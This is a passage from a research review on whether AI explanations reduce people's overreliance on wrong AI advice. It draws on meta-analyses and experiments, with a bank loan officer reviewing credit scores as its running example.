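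The usual measures also work only when there is a right answer. When people use AI to write, no single text is correct, so Welzel and Vincent measured how closely 47 participants' writing resembled an AI's suggestions. All the suggestions were accurate, so this measured the AI's influence and not the acceptance of errors. A bank could compare its officers' written reasons with the system's explanations in the same way. A close match might mean that the officers copied the explanations without thinking, or that they checked them and agreed.

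### Too many mistakes and too little at stake

Researchers often include far more wrong advice in their experiments than people would meet in practice. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI that was 86% accurate, but selected reviews on which it was right only half the time. Each participant therefore saw eight mistakes in 16 reviews, whereas a typical sample would have contained about two, too few to measure overreliance reliably.

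This can change the apparent effect of explanations. Suppose the AI in the invented example is right in only 50 of 100 cases, and the acceptance rates stay the same. Without explanations, reviewers accept 75% of right outputs and reject 50% of wrong ones, so they are correct in 62.5% of cases. With explanations, they accept 90% and reject 30%, so they are correct in 60%. Explanations now reduce reviewers' accuracy, whereas they raised it by eight points when the AI was right in 80 cases. At these acceptance rates, explanations improve accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 57% of the time.

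Researchers can recalculate accuracy for a realistic share of errors, but this assumes that people would behave as they did in the experiment, and they may not. Participants who notice many mistakes will probably become more suspicious, while a bank officer whose system is usually right may go weeks without noticing one. The officer could then accept a larger share of wrong advice than the participants did.

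The stakes in experiments also differ from those at work. Schemmer and colleagues' participants earned an extra 12 cents for each correct decision, or at most €1.92 for all 16 reviews. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people overrely less when a correct answer matters more to them, so experiments with small rewards could overstate overreliance at work. But they could also understate it, because participants have no reason to fear overriding the AI. An officer may have one, so he could accept scores at work that he would have rejected in an experiment.

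These differences have opposing effects, so a bank can't assume that its officers would accept the same share of wrong scores as participants in a study. The difference between groups with and without explanations may apply better to the bank, because both groups face the same number of errors and the same rewards. Even that comparison could mislead if people read explanations more carefully when their decision affects somebody's loan.

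## Do explanations make people less likely to accept wrong advice?

On average, explanations probably don't make people less likely to accept wrong advice. When researchers add explanations to AI advice, people make slightly more correct decisions. But where researchers have looked at right and wrong advice separately, the gain has usually come from people accepting more of the right advice, not from catching more mistakes.

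*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 33 studies from 27 articles. It averages their results, giving more weight to the more precise studies. Participants in each study classified cases, and Haag compared the share each group got right. He included only studies that put different people in each group, because people who do the same task under several conditions may improve through practice.

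The studies used different tasks, so Haag converted their results to a common unit, Hedges' g. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary within each group. A small correction prevents overestimates in small samples. If reviewers without explanations get 70% of cases right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 would mean that reviewers with explanations average 75%.

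| Comparison | Effect | 95% confidence interval | Gain if the standard deviation is 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations, compared with no support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 5.2 points |
| AI advice with explanations, compared with AI advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 0.9 points |

Most of the 0.52 gain comes from the advice itself, so a software company that quoted this figure to a bank would be accurate but could mislead the bank about the value of explanations. Only the second comparison isolates the effect of explanations. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.09 means a random person who saw explanations would outscore a random person who did not about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations made no difference.

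### Even the small gain is uncertain

Haag also checked each study for weaknesses that could distort its results, such as being unclear about how participants were assigned to groups or excluding some of them afterwards. In the 17 studies with a low risk of bias, explanations had an effect of 0.05, which was not statistically significant. The effect was 0.11 in studies that raised some concerns and 0.28 in the four with a high risk. Without those four, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant.

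Explanations may still have a small effect on accuracy. The interval for the low-risk studies runs from −0.04 to 0.14, which is compatible with a gain of about one percentage point but not with a large average gain.

No type of explanation clearly did better than the others. Compared with AI advice alone, the effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Only the effect for feature attributions was significant, but the differences between the three could easily be due to chance. The estimate for counterfactuals is especially imprecise, with an interval from −0.26 to 0.21. A bank therefore can't use these averages to choose between SHAP values and counterfactuals.

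*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) had earlier found a similar average effect from less data. It included nine articles, only some of which compared advice with and without explanations. Adding explanations had an average effect of 0.07, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30. The prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new, similar study would probably lie, ran from −0.59 to 0.74. Explanations could therefore help or harm considerably, depending on the setting.

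The results in Haag's larger collection varied less. Five unusual results accounted for most of the variation beyond chance, and removing them left the average almost unchanged at 0.10. But even a precise average for accuracy would not measure whether people had become better at rejecting wrong advice.

### How accuracy can hide overreliance

As with the invented reviewers earlier, accuracy can rise even though people accept more wrong outputs. If *a* is the share of AI outputs that are right in a yes/no task, then:

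change in accuracy = *a* × (change in acceptance of right outputs) − (1 − *a*) × (change in acceptance of wrong outputs)

Suppose the AI is right in 80% of cases and explanations raise accuracy by one percentage point, roughly the gain in Haag's second comparison. Very different changes in behaviour could produce this result:

| | Acceptance of right outputs | Acceptance of wrong outputs | Accuracy |
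|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch more mistakes | No change | −5 points | +1 point |
| Reviewers accept more of everything | +5 points | +15 points | +1 point |

In the first case, explanations work as the law's supporters hope. In the second, more applicants suffer from wrong scores that an officer should have caught. Haag pooled only accuracy, so his average could reflect either case.

The result also depends on the AI's accuracy. Haag could not test whether accuracy explained the differences between studies, because most studies either did not report the necessary data or differed too little from one another.

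### What happens when the AI is wrong

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) suspected that this problem affected earlier research. In the studies they listed where explanations had helped people, including one on predicting loan defaults, the AI was much better at the task than the people were. In one study on fake reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. Anything that made these people agree with the AI more often would have improved their results.

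They therefore chose tasks on which the AI and people were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Everyone who got advice also saw how confident the AI was, and some groups saw an explanation too. The explanation was a short written argument for logic questions, and highlighting of the words or phrases that supported the AI's answer for reviews.

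Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. On beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time with only the confidence score and 88% with highlighting for the AI's answer. The difference was small because the highlighting made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Explanations of the AI's answer had the same two effects on logic questions.

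The researchers also tried giving arguments for both answers when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with it less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. The AI was still right on 18 of the 25 reviews where its confidence was low, so someone who simply grew more suspicious of those answers would have rejected many correct ones.

Participants often liked the explanations anyway. On beer reviews, 70% found the AI's help useful when it highlighted phrases a person had chosen and adapted the highlighting to its confidence, compared with 57% of those who saw only a confidence score.

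Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its explanations were 5% more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes without help, and the researchers suggest that seeing obvious mistakes may have taught participants to rely on it less. If so, explanations do less harm where people already know enough to notice the AI's errors.

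In November 2026, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested explanations on a task closer to assessing an application. The 240 participants, who had experience of buying or evaluating used cars, judged whether sellers' asking prices were reasonable or too high. For each of 16 cars, they saw photographs, technical details and advice from a language model that was right 75% of the time. Three independent car experts had determined the correct answers. Half the participants also saw a short written explanation of the advice.

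| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Wrong advice corrected | 40.0% | 37.7% |

At these rates, people with explanations would accept about 35 more pieces of right advice and 6 more of wrong advice in 1,000 such decisions. Their accuracy would rise by about 3 percentage points, even though they would correct fewer errors. This is an effect of about 0.25 in Haag's unit, well above his average.

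The increase in following right advice is unlikely to be due to chance, but the drop in correcting wrong advice could easily be. The study therefore doesn't show whether explanations increased overreliance. Only a quarter of the advice was wrong, which makes the estimated correction rate less precise. The confidence interval is consistent with a true correction rate of roughly 32% to 44% with explanations, compared with 40% without them.

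Participants in both groups were poor at telling right advice from wrong. The signal detection measure d′, calculated from the rates in the table, rises only from about 0.27 to 0.35, and the study found no clear evidence that explanations affected right and wrong advice differently. Participants would have been right 75% of the time if they had followed every piece of advice. They averaged between 62% and 67%, depending on what they saw, because they rejected right advice about twice as often as they corrected wrong advice. Explanations improved their results mainly by reducing underreliance.

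Participants corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when they saw more detail about its reasoning. Those who saw what it had concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone, as well as its overall verdict, corrected 35.8% of wrong advice, compared with 41.9% among those who saw only the verdict. They also followed right advice more often. They found agreement between the two assessments persuasive, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not indicate that the AI was right. A bank that displays separate scores for income and payment history beside the overall score could have the same problem.

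Explanations don't always involve this trade-off. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports that the highlighting in Schemmer and colleagues' 2023 hotel review experiment led people to adopt more correct advice without making them worse at resisting wrong advice. This doesn't show that the highlighting helped them catch more errors.

### Experiments in which explanations reduced overreliance

Some studies have found that explanations make people less likely to accept wrong advice, as lawmakers hope. Reinhard, Li and Peters (2026) describe several in *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*, their review of 107 experiments. Lee and Chew (2023) found that counterfactual explanations reduced overreliance among both experts and laypeople. De Brito Duarte and colleagues (2025) compared individuals with groups and found that people tended to overrely more when they had no explanations. Weller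 and colleagues (2025) linked explanations of why the AI had made a forecast to more cases in which people correctly overruled it.

Lee and Chew's result is compatible with Haag's average of about zero for counterfactuals. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, and counterfactuals reduce acceptance of wrong outputs by 8 percentage points and of right outputs by 2. People would catch more mistakes, but their overall accuracy would not change. A bank might still welcome this if following a wrong score does more harm than overriding a right one.

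Reinhard and colleagues report, however, that in studies by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues and by Naiseh and colleagues, explanations improved overall performance but made people worse at identifying errors. Yet Reinhard and colleagues also cite Naiseh and colleagues as evidence that people rely on AI too much without explanations. Counting how many studies in the review support each side would be misleading, because studies can differ in what they compare and one study may contain results that seem to support both conclusions.

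The content of an explanation matters too. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites an experiment in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on incorrect outputs in particular. In the loan case, the officer might become suspicious if the explanation mentioned a missed loan payment but the file said the applicant had never had a loan. But the explanation about the stranger's missed payment contains no such contradiction.

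### Would people do better by just following the AI?

Even if explanations do not help officers catch more wrong scores, reviewing scores could still be worthwhile if it leads to better decisions than relying on the system alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that people with AI help did much better than people working alone (effect size 0.64). But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (effect size −0.23).

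The result depended on who was better at the task. Where people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, with an effect of 0.46. Where the AI was better, people's involvement made decisions worse than the AI's own, with an effect of −0.54. For example, one research team used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time:

| Correct answers | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
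|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI combinations did not perform significantly better or worse when the AI gave explanations. This fits the small effect Haag found, but it is weaker evidence because it rests partly on comparisons between different experiments, which may have differed in other ways too. Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest that people who are better at a task may be better at judging when to trust the AI.

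In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, reported a much larger analysis, this time of generative AI. They used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People with AI help again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). Unlike in the earlier analysis, the gain over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave explanations.

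That difference is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't show that explanations caused the larger gain. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, and they tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests. The experiments with explanations may also have used better AI or different tasks. The gain is measured against people who had no AI, so it could again be larger because people accepted more advice from an AI that is usually right. The analysis also covers only generative AI, so it would exclude an experiment on a typical credit-scoring system.

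Both analyses measure how well people and AI perform together, but the law sometimes requires human review for other reasons. A bank might keep a loan officer so that someone can hear an applicant's objections, even if the system is more accurate alone. But if the system is better than the officer at predicting repayment, the bank can't assume that the officer's review makes decisions more accurate, with or without explanations.

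### What researchers have tested, and on whom

Reinhard and colleagues' review shows that researchers rarely measure the outcome that matters most for oversight. The counts below overlap because one experiment can test several types of explanation and measure several outcomes.

| What the 107 experiments tested or measured | Number |
|---|---|
| Explanations of why the AI gave an output | 74 |
| Explanations by similar examples | 23 |
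| Counterfactual explanations | 14 |
| Trust | 51 |
| Acceptance of advice | 37 |
| Task performance | 35 |
| Recognition of errors | 7 |

Seven times as many experiments measured trust as measured whether people recognised errors. Some experiments that measured acceptance also separated right advice from wrong, so more than seven studies provide evidence on overreliance. But none of the meta-analyses above pools acceptance rates for wrong advice. To pool them, researchers would need every study's acceptance rates for right and wrong advice, with and without explanations.

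Most of the 107 experiments took place online, and many used mock-ups or invented scenarios so that researchers could control how accurate the AI was. Only a few used working AI systems. Just 19 took account of participants' expertise in the subject, although Reinhard and colleagues describe evidence that it affects how much explanations help. Their search covered leading journals and conferences on information systems and human-computer interaction up to May 2025, so it missed later work and much research from other fields.

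The tasks are also narrow. About 85% of the results in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis came from tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options. The tasks in the nine articles in Schemmer and colleagues' 2022 meta-analysis included recognising dog breeds, estimating the fat content of food, judging beer reviews and predicting whether defendants would reoffend. Researchers can check the answers to such tasks, and many of the tasks need little training.

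Many of these tasks also show participants everything they need to catch the AI's mistake. Someone who reads a beer review carefully can see that the AI has misjudged it. But the loan officer can't tell from the applicant's file and the explanation that the missed payment belongs to a stranger, however carefully he reads them. He would have to call the applicant or check the original record.

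## Why do people accept explained mistakes, and what reduces this?

Whether the loan officer checks the original payment record depends on how much work it takes, how quickly he settles on an answer and whether he feels responsible for the result. Researchers have proposed remedies for each cause but have tested some much better than others.

### Checking takes effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is partly a choice. Someone who receives an AI's answer can do the task alone, check the answer or accept it. Accepting takes almost no effort, so people check only when being right seems worth the work. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier.

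Many explanations in earlier experiments did little to make the AI's answers easier to check. Reading the AI's argument for a logic question took about as much effort as answering the question. Checking the AI's calorie estimate for each ingredient in a meal was about as hard as estimating the calories of the whole meal.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to work out which of four possible exits from a maze was the real one, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

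| What the researchers changed | Overreliance |
|---|---|
| Added the highlighted path to small or medium mazes | No clear change |
| Added the highlighted path to large mazes | Fell |
| Gave written directions instead of the highlighted path, in medium or large mazes | Rose |
| Paid 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct answer, in large mazes | Fell |

The written directions ("left, up, right") described the same route as the highlighted path, but participants had to trace it themselves. In an exploratory comparison, these directions did no better than no explanation. In another such comparison, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

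The last experiment measured how much people valued the explanations. Participants could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or accept fewer credits to see an explanation as well. They gave up about 17 credits more for an explanation in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

For the loan officer, the nearest equivalent to the highlighted path might be a link from the −30 points to the original payment record, with the borrower's name and address. Paying officers for correct decisions might also make them check more, but the bank would have to know which decisions were correct.

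But a maze is an unusually favourable case. It has one right answer, and the researchers designed explanations that always exposed the AI's mistakes. They acknowledge that methods such as SHAP do not necessarily show whether a prediction is true.

### Can the officer verify the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes the more general claim that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. It compares the maze to a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check.

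A highlighted passage doesn't always give readers enough to verify an AI's answer. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a trusted source that says so, that sentence is enough. But if it calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest, because the reviewer may conclude that the film was terrible.

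Fok and Weld list 29 experimental comparisons and classify whether the explanations allowed verification. They then look at whether people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone:

| Did the explanation allow verification? | Comparisons | People with AI beat both |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 5 |
| No | 24 | 3 |

In those three exceptions, people did as well against this standard when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanations may not have helped. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld did the classifying themselves, and the tasks differed in many other ways. The maze experiments are better evidence because they kept the task the same and varied how easy the explanation was to check.

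Feature attributions rarely let a reader verify the AI's answer. At best they expose an obvious flaw, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. But an AI can be wrong for a plausible reason, as in the loan case, and a reader who spots a bad reason may reject an answer that happens to be correct. Even a reader who correctly rejects an answer still has to solve the problem from scratch.

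Some answers can't be verified when the decision is made. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications for which the AI gives the same advice, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. The loan officer could not have learned from any explanation which borrower would default. An explanation can therefore help the officer verify the facts behind a score, but not the forecast.

They also argue that, for a single decision, being able to verify an answer matters more than having a faithful explanation. An officer might catch the stranger's payment with a checklist unrelated to how the model works. But the GDPR entitles the applicant to an explanation of the procedure actually applied to her data. A bank may therefore need one screen to help the officer check the file and a separate explanation for the applicant.

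### Accepting an answer too quickly

Easy checks help only if people bother to make them. Psychologists often distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) suggests that people rarely think deliberately about each explanation and instead form a general impression of the AI's competence, which the mere presence of explanations can improve.

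Their remedy is cognitive forcing, an interface design that makes people think before they can accept the AI's output. They borrowed the idea from medicine, where doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs, and tested three versions:

- **On demand:** people see the AI's suggestion only if they click a button.
- **Update:** people answer alone, then see the suggestion and can change their answer.
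- **Wait:** people see the suggestion after 30 seconds.

The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggested replacements by their carbohydrate reduction and similarity in flavour. When it missed the main source of carbohydrates, participants chose the ingredient to remove as follows:

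| When the AI was wrong | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's mistake | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made a different mistake | – | 27% | 26% |

For the whole decision, including the replacement, cognitive forcing raised the share of correct answers from 3% to 9%, and overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, though that fall could be due to chance. People given cognitive forcing still did much worse than those who had no AI.

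Across all the meals, people identified the right ingredient 57% of the time with cognitive forcing and 56% with ordinary explanations. Cognitive forcing made them much more accurate when the AI was wrong, but the averages imply that their accuracy when it was right fell from about 72% to 67%. The three versions of cognitive forcing did not differ significantly, so a bank can't use this experiment to choose among them.

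Participants found the forcing designs more complex. They also trusted them slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them often, though these differences were not statistically significant. There was clearer evidence that people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. A bank that chose the interface its officers preferred could therefore cause them to miss more mistakes.

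### Fixating on one answer

A recommendation can also narrow people's thinking before they have considered the alternatives. Once the officer sees "608, refuse", he may look for reasons to refuse and stop looking when he finds the missed payment. Psychologists call this influence of early information *anchoring*.

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes *evaluative AI*, which would help people compare options instead of recommending one and justifying it. For example, a system might list diseases A and C as the most likely and show evidence for and against each, leaving the doctor to decide which to investigate. Miller accepts that recommendations may still be the best approach for decisions at scale, which could include routine consumer loans.

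Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with a measure called *weight of evidence*:

weight of evidence = log [ P(evidence | option) / P(evidence | all other options) ]

Suppose 30% of borrowers who default have a recent missed payment, compared with 10% of those who repay. The ratio is 3, so the weight in favour of default is log 3, or about 1.1. A negative weight would count against default. If 10% of all applicants default, the missed payment alone raises this applicant's estimated risk from 10% to 25%.

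In the experiment, 302 people judged whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high. The AI was wrong about six of the houses. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. A second saw only that evidence. A third saw the evidence for and against all three price levels, but no prediction.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence on every option |
|---|---|---|---|
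| Overreliance | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Underreliance | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Total time in minutes | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a person gives and the actual outcome, so it penalises confident mistakes most. Showing people evidence on every option gave the best score without taking significantly longer. It also led to much less underreliance than showing the evidence for a hidden prediction, which people found hard to interpret.

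However, the overreliance figures are not fully comparable. In the two groups that never saw a prediction, "overreliance" means choosing the same wrong price as the AI, which people could do by chance or through their own mistake. The study also had no group without AI help to show how often people would choose that price on their own.

Evidence on every option also does not help when that evidence is misleading. In a smaller follow-up where participants explained their choices, all the evidence about one expensive house favoured a medium price, and every participant chose that price. The stranger's missed payment could mislead the officer in the same way, because it would appear as strong evidence against the applicant.

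In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) got less encouraging results. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics such as age and education. The AI's evidence was SHAP values, shown as charts and text. Unlike Le and colleagues, he included a group without AI and let one group decide whether to open the evidence.

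| Help from the AI | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in Brier score could be due to chance, so evidence on request may not have made people's estimates worse. But it didn't improve them either, and people took longer than with a recommendation alone. Of the 91 people who could choose, 63% opened the evidence in every round, usually clicking on both sides within a few seconds.

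Participants also described how they had made their estimates. Those without AI mentioned 3.1 characteristics on average, compared with 1.6 among those who could request evidence. Kornowicz suggests that people may have left some of the thinking to the AI, even though it had not recommended an answer.

He did not measure overreliance separately, so his results do not contradict the fall Le and colleagues found, but they cast doubt on whether showing people evidence for and against reliably improves their decisions. The AI may have been of little help, since 44% of the people working alone did better than the AI. The tasks also differed, and his 20 characteristics are harder to weigh than the six Le and colleagues used.

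### Never finding out who was right

People can hardly learn when to distrust an AI if nobody tells them when it was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed the 74 studies behind Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis. Only 10 told participants the correct answers during the main task. The typical study had no practice round and just 30 cases.

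Berger and colleagues compared the performance of people with AI to that of whichever was better alone. A positive effect means that the combination did better:

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| AI with explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% credible intervals, which contain the true effect with 95% probability if the statistical model is right. When explanations came without feedback, people and AI together performed clearly worse than the better of the two alone. With feedback, the estimate was positive, but its interval includes zero. The estimated difference between the results with and without feedback was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94.

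This comparison is between studies, and none of the 74 randomly varied whether participants got feedback. Studies with feedback may have used easier tasks or better-matched AI. The positive estimate for explanations with feedback also comes from only 24 results in four studies.

One of the four is the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people and AI together did better than either did alone, even without explanations. The re-analysis is therefore a good reason to test feedback and explanations together, but it is not yet evidence that combining them works.

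Berger and colleagues also looked at three datasets that recorded every answer. Participants learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, but only when the task gave them useful signals about whom to believe.

A bank can't give its officers the kind of feedback participants got in these experiments, because a loan can take years to default and a refusal leaves no outcome to check. But it can tell officers quickly about factual errors. If an applicant proves that a missed payment was not hers, the bank could send the corrected file back to the officer who refused her.

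### Leaving the responsibility to the AI

An officer may check less carefully if he thinks of the score as the system's decision. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues suspected in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026) that explanations could encourage this. An AI that gives reasons may look more like a colleague who has thought the matter through and can take the blame.

Researchers asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants gave a first answer and could change it after seeing the AI's. The researchers altered some of the input data so that the AI was wrong half the time. About half the participants also saw SHAP values.

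On average, participants switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 1.0 of the 12 cases, and corrected their own mistake with its help in 0.6. Those who felt they understood the AI's reasoning tended to trust its competence more and hold it more responsible for the result. Both attitudes were associated with more harmful switches. Once the researchers accounted for these attitudes, people who felt they understood the AI made fewer harmful switches. Feeling that they understand the AI may therefore help people avoid its mistakes, but also lead them to accept more of them by increasing their trust in it and the responsibility they assign to it.

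But the researchers randomised only the explanations, not how people felt about the AI. Explanations did make the AI seem more transparent, but their direct correlation with harmful switches was only about 0.1, which could easily be chance with 200 people. Participants also answered the responsibility questions after the task, so some may have followed the AI first and blamed it later.

Matschak and colleagues suggest reminding users that the final decision is theirs, and asking them to justify changing their answer to match the AI's. They did not test either remedy, but they cite earlier research in which people thought more carefully when they expected to be held accountable. A bank should still be careful about which decisions it asks officers to justify, because requiring a written justification only for overriding a score gives them another reason to follow it.

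### Misjudging one's own ability

Even an officer who takes full responsibility needs to know when his own judgement is better than the system's. Fok and Weld define appropriate reliance as following the AI when people can expect it to do better than they would. Their example is experienced photographers, who let the camera set the exposure but override it in snow because they know it often fails there.

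This is a problem of metacognition, or how well people judge their own thinking. Suppose an officer judges 60% of ordinary applications correctly but believes he gets 85% right, while the system gets 80% right. He will override the system too often, even if he understands its explanations well. Berger and colleagues cite work by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju on how an illusion of competence can hinder appropriate reliance. An officer who underestimates himself may instead follow a score he had good reason to doubt.

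SHAP values give the officer information about the model but not about his own accuracy. Feedback could give him both. If it showed that he was better than the system at judging self-employed applicants but worse with everyone else, he could leave the other files to the system and concentrate on the self-employed. He would need feedback on many cases of each kind to learn this reliably.

### Does it help to show uncertainty?

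A system can also display how confident it is, so that people know which outputs to check. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) tested this in an online experiment with 288 people, who each decided on eight loan applications. Displaying high confidence made participants follow the AI more and reduced their mental effort. This helps if the AI is usually right when it is confident, but otherwise it does harm.

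The same experiment compared four types of explanation. Feature attributions did not improve accuracy more than the other kinds of AI help did. Counterfactuals improved overall accuracy, although participants found them harder to understand. This improvement appears to have come mainly from reducing underreliance, because participants relied on the AI more when it was right.

Other results on confidence levels are mixed. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, adding a confidence level when the AI was unsure made no significant difference compared with an explanation alone. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) tested six designs for an AI that helps people with diabetes plan meals. Accuracy improved significantly when people saw confidence levels, but not when the AI asked them questions to make them reflect. Each design was tested with only 18 people, so this doesn't show that confidence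 levels work better than reflective questions.

In the loan case, a confidence level could even make the officer more likely to accept the mistake. The system treats the missed payment as fact, so it may report high confidence in the applicant's low score. To warn the officer, it would have to show uncertainty about the data, for example by flagging that it had matched the payment record by name alone.

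### Do some people benefit more than others?

Psychologists use the term *need for cognition* for how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing helped people with a high need for cognition more than people with a low one. When the AI was wrong, the share of the high group who got the whole decision right rose from 2% to 11%. In the low group, it rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance. On the simpler question of which ingredient to remove, both groups improved by similar amounts.

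Vasconcelos and colleagues found a hint of the opposite pattern when explanations were easy to check. In medium mazes, the highlighted path seemed to reduce overreliance more among people with a lower need for cognition. But this analysis was exploratory, and they found no such difference in large mazes. In their loan experiment, Cau and Spano found no significant differences in accuracy or mental effort between people with high and low need for cognition.

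A bank therefore has little basis for choosing reviewers by personality. When it introduces cognitive forcing, though, it has reason to check each officer's results, because an improvement in the average could come mostly from officers who already liked to think things through.

### What the remedies cost

Most of these remedies take extra time or make people reject more correct outputs. A 30-second wait on each of forty files would add 20 minutes to the officer's day. Estimates took about 10 seconds longer when Kornowicz offered evidence on request than when people worked alone.

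Le and colleagues' design took no extra time and cut overreliance by 21 percentage points, but it raised underreliance by 7. That seems a good trade in an experiment where the AI was wrong half the time, but less so for a system that is right 90% of the time. If people's behaviour stayed the same, then in 1,000 decisions they would accept about 21 fewer wrong outputs but reject about 59 more right ones. The bank would benefit only if accepting a wrong output did almost three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. If both errors did equal harm, the design would be worthwhile only if the system was right less than about 76% of the time.

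The highlighted path in the large mazes may have avoided this trade-off. It reduced overreliance and, in an exploratory analysis, made people more accurate overall, because they could use it to check whether an answer was right. A link to the original payment record could let the officer check a credit file for factual errors in the same way. If the name and address match, he can count the missed payment with more confidence, and if they don't, he knows why the score is wrong.

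## Do the findings hold for professionals at work?

The main findings mostly hold for professionals. Wrong AI advice also misleads doctors, and explanations have not reliably protected them. Expertise helps, but mainly when the AI's mistake conflicts with what the professional already believes. Most of this evidence comes from experiments with written cases, so researchers also use interviews, observation and workplace records to study what happens on the job.

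### Doctors and misleading explanations

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that an AI model is biased. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants took part. They read about patients with respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. About half saw only the AI's predictions, while the rest also saw heatmaps highlighting the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the AI.

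The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models. For example, one predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted bones outside the lungs, because low bone density is a sign of age. The researchers expected clinicians to notice this and ignore the prediction. The Hospitalist reports how accuracy changed from a baseline of 73% without AI:

| | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
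|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased models. Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand what a heatmap shows before they can use it to spot a flaw. Knowing a lot about lungs may not be enough. The study was an online survey of a younger-than-average group of clinicians, so it doesn't show how often this would happen on a ward.

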